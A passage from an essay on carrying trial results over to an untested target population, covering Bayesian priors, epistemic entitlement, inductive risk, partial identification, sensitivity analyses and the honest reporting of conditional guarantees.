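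√(ln *m* / 2*n*)

With 1,000 rules and 5,000 cases, that is about 2.6 percentage points. A method that chose the rule with the most errors would come equally close to the worst rule on the list. Choosing the rule with the fewest errors is clearly more sensible, whichever list the user supplies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification.

The analyst of D can justify her calculation in the same way, relative to a model that includes the premise about D. Given that premise and enough participants, reweighting by age leads to the right answer, whereas the trials' unadjusted average would usually be wrong. Model-relative justification therefore separates good methods from bad ones even when nobody can test the model.

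The guaranteed limit of 2.6 points does not justify the model, because it applies to new cases from the distribution that supplied the sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that such guarantees can hold under somewhat weaker conditions, but not much weaker ones. People in D come from a different population, so the guarantee does not cover them without the target-side assumption. The authorities of D doubt that assumption, and telling them that the calculation is correct if the assumption holds does not address their doubt.

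Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Sober that Hume was wrong to look for one assumption behind all induction, because each inference may rely on its own local assumption. But they acknowledge that each local assumption also needs justification, and that the demand for it soon leads out of machine learning and back to the original problem of induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise says that no inductive model has a justification that does not depend on further assumptions. Okasha finds this regress less troubling than Hume's circle, since an inquirer has to defend only a limited claim at each stage. This is some reassurance in D, where the claim about older people is limited enough to investigate.

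### A parameter the data do not reach

Bayesian analysts state their assumptions as a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they think before they see the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that someone whose prior expresses her real beliefs must regard the resulting predictions as the best available. She might still hope that evidence will correct a poor prior. It often does, and people with different priors usually move closer together as they share more data. The two-worlds argument was a reason to think that evidence does not correct the premise about D, and a short derivation gives the exact conditions.

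Let *d* be the target mismatch, the average gain of older people in D minus their average gain in the sources. The premise is that *d* = 0. Let θ stand for everything else that affects the trial results and the census. Assume two things:

1. p(data | θ, d) = p(data | θ)
2. p(θ, d) = p(θ) p(d)

The first condition holds because nobody in D has taken part, so the value of *d* makes no difference to the probability of the data once θ is fixed. The second is a feature of the analyst's prior, in which learning θ would not change her opinion about *d*. By Bayes's rule,

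p(d | data) = p(d) × ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ / p(data)

The integral averages the probability of the data over all values of θ, so it equals p(data) and cancels the denominator. Therefore

p(d | data) = p(d)

Suppose one analyst initially gives the premise a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4. If both priors meet the second condition, data from a million more participants in A, B and C will not change either probability. The analysts may come to agree almost perfectly about the sources, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

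More source data can also give a misleading impression of precision. Suppose an analyst's prior for *d* has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the trials measure the source gain with a standard error of 1 point. Her uncertainty about the gain in D is then √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16 points. With a hundred times as many participants, the standard error falls to 0.1, but her uncertainty about the gain in D falls only to 3.00.

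### Linking the target to the sources in the prior

The analyst can let the data affect her opinion of *d* by giving up the second condition. Suppose she thinks that older people's gains vary by region around a common average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of either 1 point or 5. She gives each value a probability of one half and assumes that D follows the same curve as the sources. Large trials show that the gains in A and B differ by only half a point. That result is about 4.7 times as probable if the standard deviation is 1, so the probability of the smaller value rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and she expects D to be closer to the sources than before. If A and B had differed by 8 points, she would have become almost certain of the larger value and much less confident about D.

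A colleague uses the same prior for the sources but thinks D's standard deviation is independent of theirs. After the same trials, he still assigns a probability of 0.5 to D having the smaller value. The trials cannot favour either prior, because both make the same predictions about every source.

A third analyst, unsure which of the other two is right, gives the link between D and the sources a probability of one half. The smaller value for D then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.66. Further trials in the sources could change the 0.82 but not the probability she gives to the link, so the link has replaced *d* as the parameter that the data do not inform. The link is the assumption that D varies as the sources do. This is close to the judgement that the regions are exchangeable, and it needs the same kind of support.

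Assuming independence is a substantive choice, not a neutral one. An analyst whose prior makes *d* independent of the sources has decided in advance that no result in A, B or C could bear on how unusual D is. It would be absurd to apply this policy to everything. Rudolf Carnap, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, rejected a general probability assignment of this type because it would never let past experience influence expectations. The analyst may have good grounds for thinking D is a special case, but she needs to argue for independence just as her colleague would need to argue for the link.

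### Trust without evidence

Some premises may need no evidence, an idea Crispin Wright develops in his half of the symposium *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004). A sceptic argues that we cannot get evidence that we are awake, because any test might be part of a dream, and concludes that we have no right to assume it. Wright agrees that we cannot get the evidence but denies that the conclusion follows. We may have an entitlement, which is a rational warrant to accept something without evidence for it. In *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright, 2014), he still describes this kind of acceptance as trust.

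Wright describes several kinds of entitlement, and two of them might seem to cover the premise about D. The first is strategic entitlement. Robinson Crusoe is starving on an island where the only food is a strange fruit that may or may not be edible, and he has no idea which. He should eat it, because he will die otherwise and the fruit can do him no greater harm. He is entitled to act on the assumption that it is edible, because he has no sufficient reason to think it isn't, and acting on that assumption is at least as good as any alternative whether or not the fruit is edible.

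The authorities of D are not in Crusoe's position. If older people would gain only 4 points, D would be better off without the programme, so acting on the premise is better than the alternative in one case and worse in the other.

The second kind concerns inquiry. Suppose someone counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. She has presupposed that her eyes and memory were working and that no books vanished during the count. She could have her eyes tested, but then she would rely on her eyes to read the result. Wright proposes that she may trust a presupposition of an inquiry if two conditions hold:

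1. She has no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

The claim about older people is a presupposition of the prediction of 8.4, because anyone who doubts the claim should doubt the prediction. Whether the claim meets the first condition depends on what the analyst knows about D. It fails the second condition because a trial in D would test it, and that trial would presuppose only things like honest record-keeping and correct arithmetic, which are much more secure than the claim.

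Wright uses a similar test to exclude the absurd case of someone who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling dice. This person presupposes that the dice are a good guide, but isn't entitled to trust them, because more secure methods could easily provide evidence against them. The premise about D is far more sensible, but it can be checked in the same sort of way.

Even if the authorities cannot wait for a trial, that practical difficulty does not meet Wright's condition, which requires an endless regress. Wright denies this kind of entitlement even to the belief in a material world. He thinks nobody knows how to justify that belief at all, but the difficulty there is not a regress of the right kind. If that belief does not qualify, neither does an assumption that merely cannot be checked before a deadline.

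Even where entitlement applies, critics worry that it permits too much. Wright himself, discussing our most basic assumptions about what the world contains, asks what would prevent an entitlement to believe in wood spirits or gods. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that his theory makes it too easy to turn a mere entitlement to accept something into a justification for believing it. In D, this would mean trusting the third premise without support, combining it with excellent trials and a reliable census, and arriving at a belief in 8.4 that appears well supported.

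Wright argues that beliefs that rest on trust need not themselves be mere trust. A person whose eyes work can know that there is a hand in front of her, even if she only trusts that her eyes work. This defence suits presuppositions that everybody in the conversation rationally trusts, but the authorities of D have doubts about the claim about older people. Wright also suggests that if there is a specific prior reason to doubt a presupposition of an inquiry, the result is no better supported than that presupposition. By that standard, the 8.4 is no better supported than the claim about older people, however large the trials were.

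In *A Dilemma for Entitlement Theory*, Jope describes entitlements as default warrants for anti-sceptical commitments, and they probably cover only commitments of that kind. The analyst may be entitled to trust her memory, or to assume that the world contains regularities. Such entitlements might answer Hume's problem of induction, but they don't establish which regularities D shares with A, B and C.

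### Adopting the premise for a decision

People often act on assumptions that they do not believe. Wright mentions drivers who treat every other motorist as a dangerous fool, and courts that presume a defendant innocent whatever the lawyers privately think. The analyst could adopt the premise about older people in this way, but she could not then believe that the gain is 8.4. Wright argues that nobody can rationally believe the result of an inquiry while undecided about something it presupposes. The analyst could believe only that the gain would be 8.4 if the premise were true.

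It is less obvious when she should adopt it. Richard Rudner gave an influential answer in 1953, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that it is probable enough, and how probable it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Before the scientists of the Manhattan Project set off the first atomic bomb, they had to accept the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wondered what probability they had demanded. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

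The two analysts of D show how this works. Suppose that older people there would gain either 10 points or 4, so that the average gain is either 8.4 or 3.6. The programme is worth its cost above 5 points, so adopting it brings a benefit of 3.4 points in the first case and a loss of 1.4 in the second. If gains and losses matter equally, D should adopt the programme when the probability *p* that the premise holds satisfies

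3.4*p* > 1.4(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed about 0.29. If D is poor and would have to close a clinic to pay for a failed programme, a loss might matter three times as much as an equal benefit. The 1.4 then becomes 4.2, and *p* must exceed about 0.55.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the premise holds | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected average gain in D | 7.92 points | 5.52 points |
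| Advice if losses and benefits matter equally | Adopt the programme | Adopt the programme |
| Advice if losses matter three times as much | Adopt the programme | Reject the programme |

If these analysts' priors have no link to the sources, no source data could settle their disagreement. But under the first set of costs they give the same advice, so the authorities may not need to know which of them is right.

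Values have a limited part in this reasoning. Elliott (2011) discusses Heather Douglas's distinction between two roles for them. In an indirect role, values affect how much evidence someone should demand. Here, the prospect of a closed clinic can raise the required probability from 0.29 to 0.55. In a direct role, values act as reasons for accepting a claim. If a minister has already promised the programme to voters, that is no reason to raise the probability of the premise from 0.4 to 0.9.

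Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. In his view, they can report probabilities and leave others to combine these with how bad each error would be. Isaac Levi objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act. Henschen maintains in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that more recent defenders of the argument, including Douglas, have not answered either objection.

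Both objections have some force in D. The second analyst advises D to adopt the programme under the first set of costs, although she thinks the premise is probably false. As Levi's distinction allows, she has accepted a policy without accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey's advice would also keep her from hiding a judgement about clinics inside a statement about test scores. But his advice works less well than usual here, because the probability she would report is her prior. If she tells the authorities only that the premise has a probability of 0.4, they may think the trials produced this number.

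Adopting a premise is also different from choosing a programme while uncertain about the premise. Suppose the authorities could instead buy, at the same cost, a rival programme that would certainly raise the average score by 6 points. An analyst who adopted the premise would compare 8.4 with 6 and choose the original programme. The second analyst, using her own probabilities, would compare 5.52 with 6 and choose the rival. When the only alternative was no programme, she would have recommended the original with or without the premise. With the rival available, adopting the premise would lead her to recommend the programme she expects to do less good.

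## Weaker assumptions, bounds and small target samples

The authorities of D could assume only that older people would gain at least 6 points, rather than exactly 10. This weaker assumption supports the same decision, because the programme is worth its cost if older people gain more than 5.75 points. An analyst can often assume a limit on the difference between source and target, rather than no difference, if she is willing to report a range instead of a single figure.

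The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from 1990 onwards under the name partial identification. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) write in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* that its central question is what we can learn about an effect when the data and assumptions do not determine a single value. The answer is an identified set, which contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions.

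### Bounds without the premise

Suppose the test is marked from 0 to 100. If the analyst assumes nothing about how people in D respond, the programme might raise everyone's score from 0 to 100 or lower it from 100 to 0. The average effect could then be anywhere from −100 to 100, whatever the trials found. Each row of the table adds an assumption or strengthens one.

| What the analyst assumes about D | Average effect | Is it above 5? |
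|---|---|---|
| Only that scores lie between 0 and 100 | −100 to 100 | Unknown |
| Younger people gain 2 points, as elsewhere | −79.6 to 80.4 | Unknown |
| Also, older people gain between 0 and 12 | 0.4 to 10 | Unknown |
| Also, older people gain between 7 and 12 | 6 to 10 | Yes |
| Older people gain exactly 10 | 8.4 | Yes |

According to Manski's law of decreasing credibility, an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. In a table like this one, the law follows almost from logic alone, because each assumption implies those in the rows above it and so cannot be more probable than they are. The law does not help to compare assumptions when neither implies the other, such as "older people in D gain at least 6 points" and "older people in D gain as much as those in B".

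It also does not show the analyst where to stop. The third row already contains two claims about D, that the programme does not harm older people on average and that they gain no more than healthy older people did in the trials. Both are plausible, but the range they give includes 5, which leaves the decision open. The assumption in the fourth row settles the decision and is much weaker than the one in the fifth.

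An identified set differs from a confidence interval, which reflects sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Asiaee and colleagues simulated a trial whose results did not carry over to the target population because an unmeasured variable differed between the two. They computed ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals assuming that the results did carry over. With 200 trial participants, these intervals contained the true target effect about half the time. With 5,000, the intervals were narrower and contained it less than 10 per cent of the time.

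### The shortfall that would change the decision

Sensitivity analysis approaches the same problem by varying the assumption and following the conclusion. Let *d* be the shortfall in D, the number of points by which older people's average gain there falls below 10. The predicted average for the region is then

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (10 − *d*) = 8.4 − 0.8*d*

This falls to 5 when the shortfall *d* is 4.25, the tipping point above which the programme is no longer worthwhile.

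The tipping point depends on the conclusion. The weaker claim that the programme would do some good on average holds for a shortfall of up to 10.5 points, at which older people would lose half a point each. The tipping point also depends on which effects are in doubt. If younger people might fall short by the same amount as older people, the average is 8.4 − *d* and the tipping point drops to 3.4.

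Sampling error further reduces the shortfall needed to change the decision. If the trials are consistent with any prediction from 7.4 to 9.4, a cautious analyst starts from 7.4, and a shortfall of 3 points is then enough.

### Bias functions

In medicine, the covariates are usually more numerous than two age groups, and the difference between trial and target may vary with them. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, describe the difference directly with what they call a bias function:

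u(a, x) = E_trial[Yᵃ | x] − E_target[Yᵃ | x]

Here *x* stands for a person's covariates and Yᵃ for the outcome she would have under treatment *a*, where *a* is 1 with the programme and 0 without it. The function gives the average amount by which people in the trial would outscore similar people in the target under the same treatment. Rearranging it and averaging over the target's covariates gives

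E_target[Yᵃ] = E_target[E_trial(Y | x, a)] − E_target[u(a, x)]

The first term on the right is the usual reweighted prediction. The second is a correction that the analyst can calculate once she has chosen *u*, though she cannot determine which *u* is correct from trial or target data. To get the effect of the programme, she makes this calculation for both treatments and subtracts.

Suppose older people in D would score 5 points lower than older people in the trials if neither group had the programme, and 9 points lower if both had it. Then u(0, older) is 5 and u(1, older) is 9. The shortfall *d* is the difference between them, 4 points, and the predicted average is 5.2. If both values were 5, they would cancel and the prediction would stay at 8.4.

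This method does not require the analyst to name the variable responsible. An earlier method, from *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018), suits a case where the trials recorded people's health but the census of D did not. The analyst can then vary the assumed share of older people in D who are healthy, and the programme is worthwhile if that share is above 37.5 per cent. Dahabreh and colleagues think such cases are less typical than those where many unknown variables are involved.

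They illustrate their method with two centres from a trial of peginterferon for chronic hepatitis C, using one as the source and the other as the target. Both centres randomized their patients, so the transferred estimate can be compared with the target centre's own results, a check the analyst of D cannot make.

### Omitted variables

A bias function can take any shape, which makes it hard to say what a reasonable one looks like. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, split the error into two parts that may be easier to think about. They suppose that a single unmeasured variable U accounts for what the covariates miss, and that the size of the effect changes in a straight line with U. Then

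target effect = reweighted effect + average of β(x) × Δ(x)

where β(x) is how much the effect changes when U rises by one unit, and Δ(x) is the average of U in the target minus its average in the trial, among people with covariates *x*.

Health in the running example fits this formula exactly. Good health raises an older person's gain from 2 points to 12, so β is 10. Four in five older people are healthy in the trials, compared with one in five in D, so Δ is −0.6. The product is −6 points for older people, or −4.8 for the whole region, which lowers the prediction from 8.4 to 3.6. The product would be zero if health made no difference to the gain, or if older people in D were as healthy as elsewhere.

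Both β and Δ depend on the units of U, which is awkward if nobody knows what U is. Asiaee and colleagues therefore restate the limit in terms of shares of variance:

|error| ≤ σ √( R²_effect × R²_selection / [V(1 − R²_x)] )

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual effects among people with the same covariates, and R²_effect is the share of that variation that U explains. The covariates explain a share R²_x of the variation in whether people belong to the trial or the target, and U explains a share R²_selection of the rest. V is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of people in the combined data who come from the trial. This version also assumes that β and Δ are the same at every value of the covariates.

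Solving for the product of the two shares gives a tipping point, which they call the robustness value. To cause an error of size *B*, U must satisfy

R²_effect × R²_selection ≥ V(1 − R²_x)(B/σ)²

In D, an error of 3.4 points would change the decision. Suppose half the people in the combined data come from the trials, the covariates explain a tenth of the variation in membership, and σ is 5 points. For an error that large, the product of the shares of each kind of variation that U explains must reach about 0.10, for instance if both shares are 32 per cent.

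Nobody can observe σ, because it depends on individual effects. The paper calculates an upper limit from the spread of scores within each arm of the trial. If that spread is 10 points in both arms, the limit is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the robustness value falls to 0.013. A hidden variable that explained 11 per cent of each kind of variation would then be enough. The limit fails if people who would score high with the programme tend to be those who would score low without it. The robustness value can therefore change by a factor of eight depending on the value used for σ, and a reader who sees only the final figure would not know that the upper limit on σ rests on an untestable assumption.

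### Bounds indexed by Λ

Asiaee, Pal and their co-authors limit the whole distribution of outcomes in *Sharp Bounds*, without mentioning a hidden variable. Among people with the same covariates and treatment, they compare how common each outcome is in the target and in the trial, and require the ratio to stay within a factor Λ:

1/Λ ≤ f_target(y | a, x) / f_trial(y | a, x) ≤ Λ

When Λ is 1, the two distributions are identical, as the full premise assumes. When Λ is 2, any given score may be from half to twice as common in D as in the trials. The bound limits the total difference, whether it comes from one strong unmeasured variable, many weak ones or a change in how staff deliver the treatment.

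To find the highest average that a given Λ allows, the analyst makes the best outcomes as common as she can and the worst as rare as she can, subject to the probabilities still adding up to 1. Suppose older people who took part scored 50, 60 or 70 in equal numbers, and those who did not scored 40, 50 or 60. The average gain is 10. With Λ at 2, she can double the share scoring 70 from one third to two thirds and halve the other two shares to one sixth each:

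(2/3) × 70 + (1/6) × 60 + (1/6) × 50 = 65

The participants' average can rise from 60 to 65, and by the same reasoning it can fall to 55. The average for non-participants can lie anywhere from 45 to 55. Older people's gain is therefore between 55 − 55 = 0 and 65 − 45 = 20 points. The lower end drops to 5.75 when Λ reaches about 1.37, and at that gain the programme stops being worthwhile.

These bounds are sharp, meaning every value inside them is compatible with the trial data and the chosen Λ. They may still be wider than an analyst would think reasonable. The lower end requires participants in D to do worse, and non-participants better, than expected. Poor health or poor schooling would more naturally lower the outcomes of both groups, but the method cannot use that knowledge.

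The table gives results from simulations by Asiaee and colleagues. They generated the data, so they know the true effect in the target and can count how often each range contains it.

| Assumption about the target | Ranges that contained the true effect | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 | Almost none | A single value |
| Λ = 1.4 | 97.6% | 1.36 |
| Λ = 2 | 100% | 2.76 |
| Only that outcomes have known limits | 100% | 14.6 |

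Allowing for a modest difference was enough to save nearly every conclusion, with bounds at most a fifth as wide as those under the weakest assumption. But a D of 1.4 worked because of how Asiaee and colleagues generated the data, so its success does not indicate the right value for D. They describe applying the method to a real trial as an important next step. They also have not yet provided confidence intervals that combine these bounds with sampling error.

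*A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (Andridge, Song and West, 2025) describes a method that has two sensitivity parameters with fixed limits. The method needs only summary figures for the target's covariates, so it could be used with a published census table when the individual records are confidential.

### The worst target that fits a selection diagram

All these methods limit how far a mechanism may change. A selection diagram instead marks which mechanisms may change but does not limit how much. When the diagram and the source data do not determine a classifier's error in the target, Jalaldoust and colleagues search all the causal models that fit both and report the largest target error among them. They call this partial transportability.

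The smallest example has one input, X, and one outcome, Y, each either 0 or 1. X affects Y, and a hidden factor may affect both, a pattern known as the bow. The target shares the mechanism for Y with the first source and the mechanism for X with the second. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X has an error rate of about 11 per cent in the first source and 6 per cent in the second. The problem is to find how high its error rate could be in the target.

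The search is manageable because only four types of people need to be considered: those for whom Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. The target must have the same shares of these types as the first source and the same share of people with X = 1 as the second. These are linear constraints on a short list of probabilities, and a computer can maximize the error subject to them. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks to represent the mechanisms.

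In their experiment, the classifier that predicts the opposite of X had the lowest worst-case error on this example, 18 per cent. However, the constraints they print seem to allow a target where its error is much higher. In the first source, about 72 per cent of people have X = 1 and Y = 0, and about 18 per cent have X = 0 and Y = 1. Suppose Y is always 0 for the first group, always 1 for the second, and equal to X for the remaining 10 per cent. This fits the source data. In the target, 14 per cent of people have X = 1, and the constraints do not determine which groups they belong to. If they all belong to the group whose Y is always 1, the classifier is right only about the 4 per cent of people who are in that group and have X = 0, so its error rate is about 96 per cent.

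The search may have missed this target, or the experiment may have included a restriction that the printed problem leaves out, so it would be unwise to treat 18 per cent as a guaranteed upper bound. A numerical search that stops too early underestimates the worst-case error.

The other experiments gave the expected results. For the three classifiers discussed earlier, the search found a target where the one that uses *W* was wrong 90 per cent of the time, while the other two did about as well as in the sources. Jalaldoust and colleagues also used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour predicted the label with 90 per cent accuracy in one source and 80 per cent in the other. If the link between colour and label could change in the target, a classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 95 per cent. The worst-case error was 65 per cent for a method designed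 to find invariant features and 25 per cent for a classifier trained on grey images.

A diagram with a node at the test score would not help the authorities of D in this way. It places no limit on what the programme does in D, so they would be left with the bounds in the first row of the table.

### Who chooses the range

Anyone who doubts that the shortfall in D is exactly zero can also doubt that it is at most 3 points. The two-worlds argument applies to the range as it did to the original premise. In the simulations of omitted variables, the guarantee depended on the limit chosen for β. The bounds contained the true effect 0 per cent of the time when the limit was too low and 100 per cent of the time once it was high enough.

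Analysts usually choose the range by looking at what they can measure. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis* recommends treating each observed covariate in turn as if it were missing and calculating the error its absence would cause. If the robustness value is 0.04 and the strongest covariate, age, has a product of 0.02, a hidden variable would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the conclusion. For Λ, Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing the outcomes of, for example, younger and older trial participants, but they call this a heuristic because such ratios are hard to estimate. Analysts can also use multi-site studies to choose the range, if D resembles the sites in those studies.

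Such comparisons assume that unmeasured variables matter no more than measured ones. That is reasonable if researchers measured the variables they had most reason to think important, but less so if they used whatever was in the register. In the earlier comparison of regions A and D, adjusting for age raised the prediction by 2.4 points, from 6 to 8.4. An analyst who assumed that no hidden variable could shift it by more than that would put the average in D between 6 and 10.8 and recommend the programme. But the hidden difference in health lowers the average by 4.8 points, twice the effect of age, so the true average is 3.6.

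Defenders of sensitivity analysis can reply that a tipping point does not require anyone to choose a range. The statement "the programme is worthwhile unless older people in D fall short by more than 4.25 points" follows from the trials, the census and the assumption about younger people. People who disagree about D can still accept it. In *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) extended a trial of depression care for 150 heart patients to two larger groups drawn from health records, and estimated a larger benefit in both groups than in the trial. They assumed the full premise, though they acknowledge that the data generally cannot verify it. A tipping point would be useful to a doctor who doubts the premise, because it would show how large a hidden difference would have to be to eliminate the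 benefit.

I find this reply convincing but limited. It leaves the reader, rather than the analyst, to decide whether 4.25 points is a lot. How the analyst expresses the tipping point may influence that decision. In D, the same tipping point is a shortfall of 4.25 points, a Λ of 1.37 or a healthy share of 37.5 per cent, given the details of each example. The first may sound remote and the second alarmingly close. It seems best to use whichever quantity people know something about.

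Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, choose such a quantity. Trials often pay participants and see them frequently, so people may stick to a treatment better in a trial than in ordinary care. Their parameter δ is adherence in the target divided by adherence in the trial, among people with the same covariates. If *m* is adherence in the trial, the average outcome for such people in the target is

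(outcome if adherent) × *mδ* + (outcome if not) × (1 − *mδ*)

Suppose, as before, that older people in region D gain 12 points if they attend regularly and 2 if they do not, and that 80 per cent of older people in the trials attended regularly. Their average gain is then 2 + 8δ, and the programme is worthwhile if δ is above 0.47. An official who has run evening classes may have no opinion about Λ but a good idea of whether attendance would fall by half.

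Ross and colleagues say that the value of δ must come from outside knowledge, either as a range or as a probability distribution. They apply their method to a trial of two drugs for opioid addiction, in which 72 per cent of patients assigned to one drug and 94 per cent of those assigned to the other started treatment. In a different trial the figures were 47 and 73 per cent, which would correspond to a δ of about 0.65 for the first drug and 0.78 for the second. This difference is evidence that adherence varies a good deal between settings, but both settings were trials, and adherence may be lower in ordinary clinics than in either.

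### What a few target outcomes add

Even a small trial among older people in D would provide evidence about *d* itself. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and treat the source gain of 10 as known exactly. With *n* people in each arm, the standard error of the estimated gain in D is √(2 × 10²/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shortfall of 4 points at the 5 per cent level, the authorities need

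n = 2 × 10² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 4² ≈ 98

in each arm, or about 200 people altogether. Detecting a shortfall of 2 points would take four times as many. If the trials in A, B and C measured the source gain with a standard error of 1 point, the number for a 4-point shortfall rises to about 193 per arm, because part of any apparent shortfall could be an error in the sources.

Results like these can change beliefs that no source data could change. In the earlier example, one analyst gave the premise a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.4, and the only alternative they considered was a gain of 4 points. If a pilot with 98 people in each arm found a gain of 5 points, the first analyst's probability would fall to about 0.02 and the second's to about 0.002.

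A pilot can also mislead if the authorities test the hypothesis that there is no shortfall, because failing to reject that hypothesis does not establish it. With 25 people in each arm and an observed gain of 9 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.5 to 14.5, so the result does not differ significantly from 10 or from 4.

The same caution applies to a more general test in *Adaptive Two-Sample Testing for Regression Discrepancy and Model Misspecification in High Dimensions* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It compares how outcomes depend on covariates in two populations, using outcomes from both, and measures the gap as the average squared difference between the two regression functions. Since two real populations are never exactly alike, the paper tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the user sets in advance. It also tests whether each regression model fits its own population,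 because two badly fitting models can look alike even when the true relationships differ.

Their starting hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance and both models fit. Rejecting it is therefore evidence against pooling the data, but failing to reject it may only mean that the target sample is small. The authorities of D would do better to reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that older people gain 5.75 points or less. If the true gain is 10 points, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with about 69 people in each arm has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting that hypothesis.

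Target outcomes are especially valuable when source data have already reduced the problem to a few candidate models. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study an analyst who has plenty of source data, a few labelled target cases and incomplete causal knowledge. In their example, she wants to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in a population with a different range of skin tones from the source population. She knows that one symptom looks different there but is unsure about the other, so she has two candidate models, one that uses only the causes and one that adds the symptom she is unsure about.

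Kostin and colleagues prove results for linear regression that depend on the margin, the amount by which the target error of the best candidate is lower than that of the others. With *k* candidates and *n* labelled target cases, her knowledge helps if the margin is larger than roughly

log(k) / n

provided that the source sample is large and the inputs do not differ too much between the domains. If the margin is smaller, no method can reliably exploit the better candidate, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. Their procedure for choosing is more elaborate than simply picking the candidate with the fewest errors in the target sample, which may need a margin of order 1/√n. With 100 target cases, ignoring constants, that is the difference between a margin of 0.01 and one of 0.1.

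Causal knowledge is thus most useful when the shift is large, because a large shift makes good candidates easier to tell from bad ones. The three classifiers from the earlier example show this, although they are not regressions. Their error rates in the target are 50 per cent for *W*, 20 per cent for the causes-only classifier and 5 per cent for *Z*. With only 20 labelled cases from the target, she could expect about ten, four and one errors respectively, and *Z* would make the fewest about nine times in ten.

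These calculations treat the labelled cases as a random sample of the target. If the pilot in D enrols volunteers who live near the one clinic that offers transport, it measures the gain among people who can easily attend. The authorities would then have to transfer that result to the rest of D. The two groups would differ less than the original source and target did, but the authorities would still have to consider a new value of *d*.

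## How to report a guarantee that rests on an untestable premise

A pilot takes time, so the authorities of D may have to decide from a written report. Any guarantee it gives them will have the form "if A, then the error is at most e", where A is a premise about the target. The usual mistake is to report only "the error is at most e". For example, the diagnostic rule for Long Beach was wrong about at most 20 per cent of patients if λ was 0.02. A hospital manager who reads only "at most 20 per cent" cannot tell that the limit depends on λ and would be 78 per cent if λ were 0.6.

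In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) uses "incredible certitude" to mean confident predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions or faulty logic. He argues that researchers are tempted to make stronger assumptions than they can defend because these lead to stronger conclusions. An analyst can keep an untestable assumption indefinitely without making a logical error, so her readers will learn about it only if she tells them.

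### How conditions get lost

In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, predicted that new health-care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Nobody had observed the legislation in operation, and its cost would depend on how patients, doctors and insurers responded. The director's 25-page letter gave no range and did not document the method. *The New York Times* reported the estimate without questioning it.

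The same letter did give a range for the following decade, from a quarter to half a per cent of national income. The director explained that people's health, insurance and medical care could change in ways that were very hard to predict. Manski objects that such changes could begin soon after the legislation passed, so it made no sense to express uncertainty only after the first ten years.

Adding a verbal caveat does not solve the problem if the report still gives a single number. In 2017 the CBO predicted that a bill to repeal part of the same legislation would reduce deficits by $337 billion. This time it acknowledged that people's responses were hard to predict and that its estimates were uncertain. But it did not quantify the uncertainty, as Manski (2018) points out in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*. Readers could learn that the figure might be wrong, but not whether it might be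 off by $10 billion or $300 billion.

Manski's main complaint about drug approval is that its assumptions are seldom questioned because they have been used for so long. He says the US Food and Drug Administration essentially assumes that patients will respond as the trial's volunteers did, and that a drug will work in ordinary care as it does in a trial where neither doctor nor patient knows who is taking it. Many trials also end too early to measure the outcome that matters, so the agency has to assume, for example, that an effect on cholesterol predicts an effect on heart attacks. Manski calls extrapolation from untenable assumptions "wishful", but he does not measure how often these assumptions fail.

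Researchers can also avoid stating a premise by answering a different question. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that we should judge a study first by its internal validity, which is the credibility of its findings for the people studied, and only second by whether the findings apply elsewhere. A researcher who follows this advice may report only the average effect among her participants. In region A, where half the people are older, she would report a gain of 6 points, which is true and requires no premise about D. But an official in D who wants to use the result has to work out the effect there herself, perhaps by assuming that D would gain 6 points too.

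An analyst can fix the value of a parameter without mentioning it. Ross and colleagues observe that most applications ignore the possibility that payments and frequent visits make people adhere to treatment better in a trial than outside it. An analyst who never mentions adherence has in effect assumed that it is the same in both settings, which means δ = 1 in their notation.

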